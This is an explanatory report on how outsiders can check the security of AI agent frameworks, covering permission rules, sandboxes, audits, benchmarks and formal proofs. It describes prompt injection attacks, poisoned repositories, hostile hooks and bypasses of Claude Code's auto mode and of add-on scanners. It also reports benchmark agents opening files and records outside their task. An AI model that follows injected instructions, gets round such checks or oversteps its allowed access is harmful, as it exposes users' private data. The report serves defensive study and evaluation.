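# Third-party assurance for AI agent frameworks

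## What an agent framework does and why its users need outside evidence

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running programs and sending messages. The model only produces text. The software around it, known as an agent framework or harness, runs the model in a loop, supplies its tools and context, and permits or blocks the actions specified in the model's output. Examples include three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Most people who depend on such a product did not write it, and few could read all of it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents, totaling roughly four million lines.

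People use the terms loosely. Barbaste and colleagues reserve "framework" for a library that developers use to build agents, such as LangChain, but they add that the distinction between these libraries and finished products is disappearing. Users need the same evidence about both. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes a definition with four parts: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of the model's input; and at least one control that works even if the model's output violates its instructions. Security depends mostly on that control.

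### One action, step by step

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program whose tests fail. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex CLI, and other frameworks work in much the same way. The framework assembles a prompt from the user's request, its own instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as the shell command `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The request is a short piece of structured text, and the command has not run yet.

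The framework now compares the command with its permission rules. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes three kinds of rule: deny, ask and allow. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first one that matches. In manual mode, if a command needs approval, the user can approve it once, approve every later command of the same form, or refuse. After approval, the framework runs the command, adds the output to the model's prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls before the model writes its answer.

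The check has to sit in the framework because outsiders can influence the model. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions that make the user's email agent gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. This attack requires an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. A coding agent with a shell and a network connection usually meets all three conditions. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user's request, the contents of a file and the output of a tool all reach one model, which cannot tell them apart. The model may therefore disregard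 a line in the prompt such as "never open secret files" and follow an outsider's instructions instead.

### The parts a user relies on

A permission check is applied to an action before it starts, and a sandbox confines the action while it runs. The operating system denies the running process access to any file or network address outside a set boundary, whatever the command looked like. Barbaste and colleagues found no built-in sandbox in five of their eleven systems as of July 2026, and in Claude Code the user had to switch it on. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a comparison of five frameworks, likewise found permission checks but no sandbox in OpenCode, one of the larger open-source agents. The developers of another, Pi, defend the omission by arguing that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That is a fair point about partial sandboxes,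 but omitting the sandbox leaves Pi's users without any such boundary.

Tool connectors link the agent to other services, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The sandbox does not always cover them. According to Bolin, Codex sandboxes only its own shell tool, and tools that the user connects through MCP must provide their own safeguards. *A Security Framework for Coding Agents and their Harnesses* (2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, adds that a remote tool server can change after the user has granted it permission.

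The framework also stores credentials. According to Anthropic's settings documentation, Claude Code keeps the user's login session, connector settings and decisions about which projects to trust in one configuration file. The framework's own files therefore belong on any list of secrets. The framework also keeps an audit log, but Li and colleagues note that the agent writes this log itself, which makes it poor evidence about an agent that an attacker has hijacked. Finally, the framework receives new versions through an update channel, and whoever controls that channel can replace every other part.

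### Who has to trust the code, and what they can see

The person who installs a framework can read its settings and watch the approval prompts. If the source is open, as it is for Codex CLI, they can in principle read the code too. Closed products are hard even for specialists to examine. Barbaste and colleagues could study Claude Code only through a source snapshot that was already in circulation. Reading published code also does not show that the downloaded package was built from it.

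A firm that deploys the framework to its staff can inspect the settings on its own machines, monitor their network traffic, commission tests, write demands into the contract and impose managed settings. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) ranks the options for such firms. Instructions in a project file are only requests, permission rules control the agent, and a sandbox adds limits enforced by the operating system. Users can undo all three, but not managed policy. How the rules combine can still surprise an administrator. In guidance updated in August 2026, the University of Vermont tells its staff that users cannot override a managed deny rule, but that the sandbox merges file rules across levels and lets permission to read override a denial, so users can widen their own access. The firm normally cannot see the maker's build machines or release process.

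An outside service that someone else's agent contacts, such as a shop or a bank, knows the least about the agent's framework. It receives requests over the network but cannot read the settings behind them. It therefore cannot tell whether the framework prompts the user for confirmation before a payment, or even whether the framework is the product named in the requests. The Frontier Model Forum observes that existing login standards assume software with predictable behaviour and a single authenticated party. A valid login shows whose account is in use, but not what software is making the decisions.

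Evidence about a framework can come from three kinds of source. First-party assurance comes from the maker, through documentation or internal tests. Second-party assurance comes from the user or customer, such as a firm that tests a product before buying it. Third-party assurance is evidence that someone who is neither maker nor user has produced or checked. A maker's mathematical proof about its own code can qualify, because outsiders who can run the proof checker themselves don't have to take the maker's word for the result. First-party evidence has some value, and most of the failures in the next part come from Anthropic's own candid documentation. But the maker decides what to look for and what to publish. A private user rarely has the means to fill the gaps, and an outside service lacks the access to try.

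### One promise and five conditions

Many users would want a promise that no file marked secret leaves their machine through a coding agent. For that promise to hold on a given day, someone has to write the user's intention down as a rule, code has to apply the rule, a build process has to turn the code into a package, the machine has to run that package, and whatever evidence the user holds has to concern the version that is running. A failure at any point breaks the promise. Apart from the tampered package, the examples here are behaviours that Anthropic documents for Claude Code.

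1. The rule says what the user means. A user who denies reading of `/secrets/**` in the personal settings file has blocked a folder inside Claude Code's own configuration directory. The project's `secrets` folder stays open, because the leading slash ties the path to the place where the settings live.
2. The code enforces it on every action. A rule against reading a file covers the framework's own file tools and the shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`. It misses a Python script that opens the file itself.
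3. The installed package was built from that code. Attackers can tamper with a package while the public source stays clean, as happened with LiteLLM, a library that some frameworks use to reach models.
4. That package and its configuration are what runs. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a business login, an add-on called a mod can approve an action that a deny rule refuses. The package is genuine and the rule is still in its file, yet the action goes ahead.
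5. The evidence still fits the version in use. Claude Code checks files that a user or agent feeds to a command with the `<` sign only from version 2.1.257 onwards. A favourable test of that version is no evidence about a laptop with the one before.

The rule is harder to get right than the slash example suggests, partly because the word "leaves" is ambiguous. A framework that relies on a hosted model sends whatever the agent reads to the model's provider as part of the next prompt. A rule that permits reading a secret file but forbids uploading it therefore breaks the literal promise the first time the agent reads the file. Some users trust the provider and will not mind, but others will mind very much, and inspecting the code cannot show which kind of user wrote the rule.

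Having a model write the rules may not help. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the meaning. The figure may not carry over to other benchmarks or to lists of permissions. However, the survey describes translations that are well formed but wrong, and models would probably make the same kind of error when writing permissions.

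### Reference monitors and the trusted computing base

The requirement that a check cover every action is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined for the US Air Force how one computer could hold classified data and also serve people without clearance to see it. Anderson's panel worried most about malicious users who had legitimate access and could run their own programs. It proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind the attempt may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells.

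Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can switch it off. It must run on every access, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases and there is no basis for certifying the system. He assessed GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against these requirements. Most of it ran in a mode that suspended the memory checks, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse completely. Two of the agents in the study by Barbaste and colleagues each have more than half a million lines of code.

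An agent under prompt injection is like Anderson's malicious user because it has legitimate access but serves someone else's aims. Li and colleagues conclude that a rule written in the prompt meets none of Anderson's three requirements. Checks inside individual tools do a little better but are easy to bypass. In their experiments, a file write that the file tool refused succeeded through the shell. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor at the boundary between an isolated agent and the host machine, where all input and output must pass, because a monitor at the tool layer sees only the actions that the agent declares. Even then, the protection depends on how the system is installed. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) acknowledges that it assumes every action reaches its enforcement gate, and that the people deploying the gate must set it up so that this is true.

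The trusted computing base of a security guarantee is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, deservedly or not. The term is later than Anderson's study, but the idea is already there. For instance, Anderson asks that compilers be free of hidden "trap doors" or that someone check their output independently. For the promise about secret files, the base includes the policy engine (the component that checks a proposed action against the written rules and decides whether to allow it), the code that passes actions to it, the settings file, the sandbox, the operating system's kernel, the compiler that built all these and the hardware underneath.

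An outsider does not have to check a model unless the framework lets a second model approve commands, which *Tether* (2026) describes as the practice in many production systems. The guarantee then depends on a component that nobody can analyse completely, and Li and colleagues found that one such monitor receives text that the agent controls. A small, separate policy engine is attractive because it leaves an outsider with fewer things to check.

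### Putting the evidence together

Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power organise this kind of evidence in an assurance case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting them. They record known objections next to the steps those objections challenge. Here the main claim would be the promise about secret files, and the five conditions would be its subclaims. Under "the code enforces it on every action", a tester might file a report that the agent tried forty ways to read a marked file and failed each time. Whoever writes the case then has to explain why those failures show that every other way would fail too. If someone objects that none of the forty attempts used a connector outside the sandbox, the objection stays on record until somebody answers it. An assurance case can still be wrong, but readers can find its weak step more easily than they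 could in a folder of certificates.

Each condition needs its own kind of evidence. Audits and tests help show whether the rule matches what the user means, because a person can compare it with the user's purpose and try it on real files. Formal proofs help show whether the code enforces the rule on every action, at least for actions that reach the policy engine. Reproducible builds let anyone repeat the build from source and compare the result byte for byte, which helps show whether the installed package was built from that code. Remote attestation, a hardware-signed report of what a distant machine has loaded, helps show whether that package and its configuration are running. Certification helps show whether the evidence still fits the version in use, but only to the extent that the scheme repeats its tests when the software changes.

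## Auditing the source code and testing the running framework

In a code audit, security specialists who did not write a program read its source and look for ways to break it. In a behavioural test, they run the finished program, give it tasks and record what it does. An audit can find flaws that no test has triggered. When a language model picks the actions, the program may also behave in ways that nobody would have predicted from the source, and testing can reveal this behaviour.

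### How a code audit proceeds

The client and the auditors first agree on the scope of the audit and on one commit to examine, which is a snapshot of the source code identified by a hash. In January and February 2026, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits audited ExecuTorch, a library that runs AI models on phones and other small devices. According to OSTIF, a fund that supports open-source security work, they concentrated on the parsing of model files, memory safety in the C++ code and checks on the data that the library reads. The audit therefore provides little evidence about other parts of ExecuTorch. Likewise, an audit of a coding agent's permission code that left out the tool connectors would be weak evidence for the promise about secret files, because a connector may run outside the sandbox.

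The auditors then write a threat model, which lists what needs protection, who might attack it and what the attacker already controls. For a coding agent, they normally assume that an outsider controls the text of any web page, email or code repository the agent reads, but not the user's keyboard or operating system. These assumptions can determine whether the auditors count a behavior as a flaw. For example, running a command from a project settings file without asking is a serious flaw if the project came from a stranger, but may just be a convenience if the user wrote the file.

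In manual review, auditors trace untrusted input through the code. For the secret-files promise, they would list every way an action can open a file or send data, and confirm that each goes through the permission check. Some flaws can't be traced to a single line of code. In one such case, Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, examined an application that answers questions about documents its users upload. The documents could come from anyone, but the application had no defence against hostile ones, and the auditors got it to give harmful health advice. They found the flaw by thinking about the threat model.

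Static analysis tools scan code without running it and flag risky patterns, such as outside text that ends up in a shell command. They are practical to run on every change, but a person has to sort the results. getcommit.dev's *MCP Security Landscape 2026* (2026), a vendor's scan of popular tool connectors and libraries, flagged one critical flaw in the official Python library for MCP, but it was a false alarm. All 15 findings in Microsoft's Playwright connector were in test files.

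In fuzzing, a program feeds the code huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Ada Logics set up fuzzing for one AI project, and it has since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. A permission check is harder to fuzz because its worst failure, allowing something it should block, doesn't cause a crash. Auditors need an independent way to detect this failure. For instance, they could run each generated command in a disposable machine and see whether it opened a file the rule should have protected.

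Finally, the auditors rate the severity of each finding, usually by how much damage an attacker could do and how easily. They report the findings privately to the maker. After the maker fixes them, the auditors check the fixes, because a patch may block the example in the report without fixing the underlying flaw. A complete report gives the status of every finding and names the commit the auditors rechecked. It describes only that commit, so new releases can make it out of date.

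### Published audits of frameworks and their parts

Few independent audits of agent frameworks follow all these steps in public. The broadest is by Ada Logics, which audited 25 popular open-source AI projects between late 2024 and early 2025 with OSTIF's support. The projects included the agent libraries LangChain and LlamaIndex, the agents AutoGPT and AgentGPT, and the coding assistant gpt-engineer. The auditors spent four hours manually reviewing each project, which they call a significant constraint, but still found ten vulnerabilities specific to AI software. In one, an application pasted a stranger's text into a prompt without removing the markers that separate ordinary messages from privileged ones, so the stranger could write text that looked like the system's own instructions.

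Korczynski and Korczynski also looked at the projects' security practices. Nineteen of the 25 ran no static security analysis, and 16 had no policy for reporting flaws. Twenty relied on packages with known vulnerabilities. None consistently had two maintainers approve each change. These figures are almost two years old, and the projects may have improved. To protect confidentiality, the auditors did not say which flaw belonged to which project, so someone who depends on LangChain cannot learn from the audit which flaws it had.

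The more recent *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) is an independent analysis of ten software kits for building MCP clients and servers, the libraries on which tool connectors depend. The researchers looked for places where the kits depart from the protocol's specification in ways an attacker could exploit, and listed 1,265 potential risks. They reported a random sample of 26 to the maintainers, who acknowledged 20 and gave five high priority. If the sample was representative, maintainers would acknowledge about 970 of the full list, though with only 26 reports the plausible range is about 730 to 1,130. An acknowledged risk may not be exploitable in a given product. The maintainers agreed that reporting so many risks one by one was impractical, and invited the researchers to contribute their tools to the protocol's conformance tests.

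OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that acts across a user's computer and online accounts, has received considerable outside attention. *OpenClaw Security Report*, by the security company CertiK, reviews the framework's architecture, components and supply chain, and illustrates the risks with known vulnerabilities. It advises people without technical skills to wait for a more mature version. The report is a useful survey of where the framework can fail, but it does not audit a single commit line by line. CertiK based its analysis on data available before 18 March 2026 and warned that such systems were changing extremely fast.

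Other published "audits" involve even less. Grith's *We Audited the Security of 7 Open-Source AI Agents*, on a security vendor's blog, compares sandboxes, permissions and the handling of untrusted input, drawing partly on published advisories and other people's research. *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* (northecho-dev, 2025) reports a month's work by a self-described newcomer to security research, who kept finding the same pattern of flaw across different languages and designs. That a beginner could do this in a month suggests that few experts had looked before. Readers should check that an "audit" states the commit examined, its scope and the effort involved before giving it much weight.

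The most concrete outside evidence on sandboxes in this group concerns the general-purpose components that developers can use to build them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. These include a high-severity memory flaw in Firecracker, which runs programs in small virtual machines, that affects the host computer, and a medium-severity flaw in runc, which starts containers, that let a container image write to the host's files. If a developer uses either component to confine an agent, it is part of the trusted computing base, even if the framework's own code has no flaws.

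### Open code and closed clients

Ada Logics did not coordinate with the 25 projects beforehand and could download their code without asking permission. To examine a closed product, an outsider needs the maker's permission or leaked code, or must reverse-engineer the software, which is slow. The maker also usually decides which findings to make public.

Claude Code gives a rough idea of what closed source code can hide. After its source leaked in 2026, a researcher at Phoenix Security confirmed three vulnerabilities in the default configuration, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, which is harshly critical of the company. In all three, the program inserted unchecked text into a shell command, one of the best-known mistakes in software. Anthropic classed two of the reports as informational. The two sides may have been using different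 threat models, as a shell command that only the user can influence is much less alarming than one that a stranger can. Outsiders could not debate the severity of these flaws until they had the code.

Auditors can attack a closed product from outside, using methods such as threat modelling and adversarial testing that don't require source code. Trail of Bits used both on the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser and identified four prompt injection techniques that could extract private Gmail data. Such work can show that a product fails, but auditors who see only its behaviour cannot confirm that every route to a file goes through the permission check, because they don't know all the routes.

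### Estimating what two teams missed

Readers of an audit report care more about the flaws the auditors missed than the ones they list. If two teams review the same commit independently, readers can estimate how many flaws both teams missed from the overlap between their lists. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing a first catch and then counting the marked fish in a second.

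Suppose team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. Team B found 6 of the 20 flaws known from team A, or 30 per cent. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 15 flaws are 30 per cent of the total, so the total is 15 / 0.3 = 50. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

total ≈ 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, which leaves about 21 of an estimated 50 unfound. The estimated total is rough because it depends heavily on a small overlap. It would have been 75 with four flaws in common and about 38 with eight.

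A larger problem is that the formula treats all flaws as equally easy to find and the teams as independent, but auditors learn from the same books, run the same tools and work through similar checklists. Suppose a framework has 100 flaws. Each team has a 50 per cent chance of finding each of the 40 easy ones and a 5 per cent chance of finding each of the 60 subtle ones. On average, each team finds 23 flaws and the two lists share about ten. The formula then gives 23 × 23 / 10.15, or about 52, roughly half the true number. The lists overlap heavily because both teams found many of the same easy flaws, which makes the teams look more thorough than they were. A flaw that neither team could find, perhaps because both contracts excluded the connectors, does not affect the estimate.

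The estimate can also be too high if the teams divide the code between them, because they will then find few of the same flaws even if the code has few in total. But auditors working on the same scope usually share blind spots, so 21 is better treated as a low estimate than a central one. Two runs of one AI model would probably share more blind spots than two human teams. The method also needs both teams' full lists of findings. A second team that audited LangChain could not compare its findings with those of Ada Logics, because the published report does not show which findings belong to LangChain.

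### Code review by AI

AI models have made the search for flaws much faster. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' success rate on CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. In *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)* (Gibler and Guido, 2026), the head of the auditing firm Trail of Bits says its AI-assisted auditors find 200 bugs a week "on the right engagements". The firm also reports that a model took one day to build a fuzzing campaign for zlib, a widely used compression library, a task that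 once took skilled researchers weeks.

Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* that the flaws found in a review of 25 projects included silently disabled protections. This kind of flaw matters most for a permission system, because a user who reads the settings will believe a safeguard is on, and an ordinary test that never triggers the safeguard will not reveal that it is off.

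Human checking now takes the most effort. Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October 2026 but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It responded with a free scanning service for open-source projects, described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*. Maintainers can ask for reports that no person has reviewed, but they then have to do the checking themselves. Cornelißen (2026) recounts in *Glasswing* that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, received five "confirmed" findings from Anthropic's Mythos model in May, and that hours of checking left one low-severity flaw. In one analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude also rated severity higher than maintainers did, classing 91.5 per cent of findings as critical or high, compared with the maintainers' 51.3 per cent.

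### The repair backlog

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. On 9 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck published *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, a critical review of the public ledger in which Anthropic records its models' findings. The review counts 37,966 findings, of which 217 are marked as fixed. Since early September the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The press then reported the low number of fixes, for instance in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

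Cornelißen compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard and found its figures accurate but its interpretation too harsh. The 217 are entries with the status "fixed" in the ledger, while the dashboard counts 629 findings for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. Most of the 37,966 are candidates that nobody has yet reported to a maintainer, so nobody could have been expected to fix them. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the review's tone.

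It is fairer to compare patches with reports. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard showed that maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws, or 12 per cent. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted figures from the same page of 1,596 reports and 97 patches, or 6 per cent. The share with a patch doubled in five months, while the number without one roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Anthropic's own numbers support VulnCheck's central complaint that discovery is outpacing repair, although some of the reports are recent and repairs take time.

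The two sides also disagree about how many findings are real. Anthropic reports a true positive rate of 94.2 per cent, which VulnCheck doubts because 419 findings were withdrawn and more than 1,600 were duplicates. The rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms have reviewed, about 17 per cent of the total, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look severe. Bugs also count as valid even if someone else had already reported them or the maintainer will not fix them. Results at curl were much worse. VulnCheck says that of 34 published reports, curl decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, while nine are still open. That count relies on a post by Stenberg that Cornelißen could not see. Curl may also be an unusually hard target after decades of scrutiny.

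The number of flaws that an AI review found is therefore a poor guide for choosing an agent framework, because a long list may reflect either bad code or a thorough search. The number and age of confirmed findings that remain open are more useful, since attackers can run similar models on the same public code. Users also have to install a patch after its release, and Anthropic notes that its count of patches does not show how widely they have been installed.

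### Testing the running framework

A tester could check the promise about secret files without reading any code. The tester creates files marked secret, puts a unique string in each, sets the deny rule and gives the agent both ordinary and hostile tasks. A separate machine records everything that leaves the computer, and the tester then searches the recording for the strings. In TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model*, Michael Sromin of Lasso Security recommends planting secrets like these because an exact match needs no judgement. The search misses secrets that the agent has encoded or paraphrased, and the recording machine must be able to decrypt any encrypted traffic. An AI could grade the outcome instead, but its grades can be inaccurate. In Lasso's tests, attacking agents that graded themselves would have reported a success rate of about 42 per cent, when the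 true rate was 25 per cent.

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessAudit, a test of this general kind with 210 tasks in eight domains, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. The user's request is always harmless, but each task includes tempting files, records or tools outside the task's scope. The agents work with simulated services, and a logging system they cannot see records every tool call, resource access and message between agents. The logs are needed because an agent can return a correct answer after opening files it should not have opened, and a test that checks only the answer would pass it.

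Liu and colleagues ran ten combinations of model and framework, mostly with teams of agents. They scored each on how well it stayed within bounds, where 1 means no violations and serious violations lower the score more than minor ones. Access to resources was the weakest area, with scores from 0.14 for GPT-5.4 in Codex to 0.71 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw. The agents mostly chose sensible tools but applied them to the wrong files or records. On average, more than half of the agents in a team committed at least one violation per task. Violations rose with the number of actions, and the combinations that completed more work tended to have worse safety scores. Hidden instructions in the material that agents read caused the largest drop in performance.

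The overall score is the safety score multiplied by a weighted average of task completion (70 per cent), validity of individual actions (15 per cent) and stability under disturbance (15 per cent). An agent that completes its task perfectly but ignores every boundary therefore scores zero. Even the best overall result is poor. The paper's text gives it as 0.32, but its table shows 0.41 for Gemini in OpenClaw, which matches the formula.

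The models tested date from the first half of 2026, and Anthropic has since replaced the two Claude models in the set. The benchmark also appears to log forbidden access after it happens, whereas a deny rule would try to prevent it. The scores therefore show how often agents cross a boundary that depends largely on their own judgement. They are a good reason to have an enforced rule, but they do not measure how well any framework's rules work.

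A test can also include the person who approves the agent's actions. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts by default on several plans. Willison (2026), under the same title, describes an experiment behind the decision, in which testers replaced one ordinary permission request during a session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of 1,053 paid participants refused it, whereas the automated check would have blocked 89 per cent. Paid participants may be less careful with a borrowed machine than people are with their own. Even so, an audit that only confirmed that the approval prompt always appears would have missed how little protection it provides.

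### Same model, different framework

A user who picks a framework wants to know what the framework itself contributes, and to measure that a tester has to hold the model fixed. HarnessAudit includes three such pairs. Each model ran once in OpenClaw and once in its own maker's framework, with these safety scores:

| Model and its maker's framework | Tools: OpenClaw / maker's | Resources: OpenClaw / maker's | Information flow: OpenClaw / maker's |
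|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0.39 / 0.48 | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 0.42 / 0.65 | 0.18 / 0.34 | 0.53 / 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 0.62 / 0.36 | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.52 |

Claude Code did better than OpenClaw throughout, and Codex did worse. Liu and colleagues attribute the worse result to GPT-5.4 taking many more actions in Codex, which also let the model finish more of its work.

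*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) isolates the framework's effect more tightly. The researchers gave a Claude Opus model byte-identical copies of a booby-trapped code repository in Claude Code and in Copilot CLI, another coding agent. The model detected the attack in all ten runs in Claude Code but in only nine of 30 in Copilot CLI, a difference that chance would produce about once in 9,000 experiments. The researchers attribute this to Claude Code pausing before it executes a command, which gives the model a chance to respond to warning signs, whereas Copilot CLI runs the command and then reports. On a variant of the attack, Copilot CLI did better because its built-in prompt puts more stress on security. The study therefore shows that the choice of framework matters, without establishing which one is safer.

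Other researchers find that the model matters more. In *Trojan Horse* (2026), which also uses poisoned repositories, changing the model inside a fixed framework moved the attack success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points. The researchers conclude that an agent's security depends largely on the model and that the framework only adjusts it. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) reports almost the opposite for attacks through hooks, which are commands that a framework runs automatically at set points. Success rates in Codex CLI, OpenClaw and Claude Code hardly changed from model to model, with a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points, but they differed between frameworks.

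These results are consistent because the two attacks rely on different components to carry out the harmful step. A poisoned repository has to get the model to do it, so a more cautious model helps a great deal. A hostile hook mostly needs the framework to run it, so the model has little influence. The promise about secret files is supposed to hold even when the model has been fooled, which makes the hook result more relevant to it. *Trojan Horse* advises makers to invest in safer models rather than in the framework's guardrails alone. Doing so may well reduce the number of successful attacks, but it leaves outsiders relying on a component they cannot inspect.

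A test result therefore applies to a particular model, framework version and group of settings. In *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that are stored in material a framework keeps and take effect later, the model GPT-5.6-Sol scored 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex CLI. But the Claude Code runs skipped permission checks, so that score is weak evidence of what would happen with the checks on. Attacks succeeded in 25.8 per cent of 279 matched cases, and in at most 2.5 per cent when the researchers removed any one stage, such as the storage of the hostile material or the later trigger. A tester who starts every trial with a clean framework and stops after one session would miss nearly all of these attacks.

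### What a clean test record implies

Suppose a framework passes every trial. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 5,000 random trials puts the failure rate below about 3 / 5,000, or 0.06 per cent. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 relevant actions a day could still fail about once every eight days. For very small samples, the approximation slightly overstates the maximum failure rate. The ten detections out of ten in Claude Code are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent.

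Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test Claude Code's auto mode against 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.42 per cent on the attack success rate. However, Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If a scenario tends to end the same way every time, the repeats add little information and the effective number of trials is closer to 72, which raises the limit to about 4 per cent.

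Even that limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool as the 72 scenarios, and real attackers can try others. Suppose one input in a million gets past a permission check. Five thousand random trials would have a 99.5 per cent chance of missing it, and the tester could correctly report a failure rate below 0.06 per cent. An attacker who finds that input can send it repeatedly and succeed almost every time. The trials measure how often the check fails on random inputs, but the user needs to know whether any input gets past it and how hard that input is to find.

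This is roughly what happened to auto mode within weeks. At the end of August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5, one of the models with the clean record. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, calls Rehberger one of the most credible researchers in the field. By Crosley's account, the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs, and a variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger cautions that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. Still, one attack that works most of the time is enough to break a promise that no secret file leaves the machine.

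Products that inspect other people's code for attacks have the same weakness. Trail of Bits bypassed five scanners meant to detect malicious agent add-ons, including Cisco's and the one that guards ClawHub, an add-on marketplace. A scanner's record on past samples could not have predicted this, because the testers designed their samples to get through. To learn how a scanner performs against attackers, a tester has to adapt each attempt after the last one fails, as an attacker would, and then report the time and skill used. If the tester still fails, the user learns how much effort one team spent without success, which is useful but doesn't set an upper limit on the scanner's failure rate.

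## Proving that a policy engine enforces its rules

A framework that has resisted every attack so far may still fail against the next one. A formal proof can rule that out because it covers every possible input. To produce one, a person describes the program mathematically, states a property that should always hold, and writes an argument that it does. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step.

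Vendors use the phrase "formally verified" for quite different claims, and three of them matter for the promise about secret files:

- The engine follows its language's definition. If the written rules forbid an upload, the engine answers deny.
- A given policy has a stated property. For instance, nothing in the user's rules, taken together, permits the upload of a marked file.
- Every action reaches the engine. No upload happens without a check.

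Proving one of these three claims does not prove the other two. A correct engine will still enforce a bad rule, and even a good rule has no effect on a program that bypasses the engine by opening its own network connection.

### Cedar and AgentCore Policy

Cedar is an open-source language for writing permissions, developed by Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each rule begins with "permit" or "forbid" and covers some combination of who is acting, what they want to do and what they want to do it to, often with an extra condition. Two rules for the secret-files promise might look like this, slightly simplified:

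```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Upload", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Upload", resource)
when { context.input.path like "secrets/*" };
```

The first rule permits all uploads and the second forbids uploads from the `secrets` folder. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a single matching forbid rule overrides any number of matching permit rules:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit rule matches) and (no forbid rule matches)

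The order of the rules makes no difference, so nobody can open a gap by moving a line.

AgentCore Policy, part of AWS's service for running agents, uses Cedar and became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It checks tool calls at a gateway between the agent and the remote tools. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway takes the user's identity from a login token, the action from the tool's name, and the other details from the tool's arguments, and sends them to Cedar as one request. A prompt injection can change the arguments, because the model writes them, but it cannot change the identity in the token. A gateway with a policy attached blocks everything the rules do not permit, and omits tools the rules would always deny from the list it gives the agent, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock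 AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

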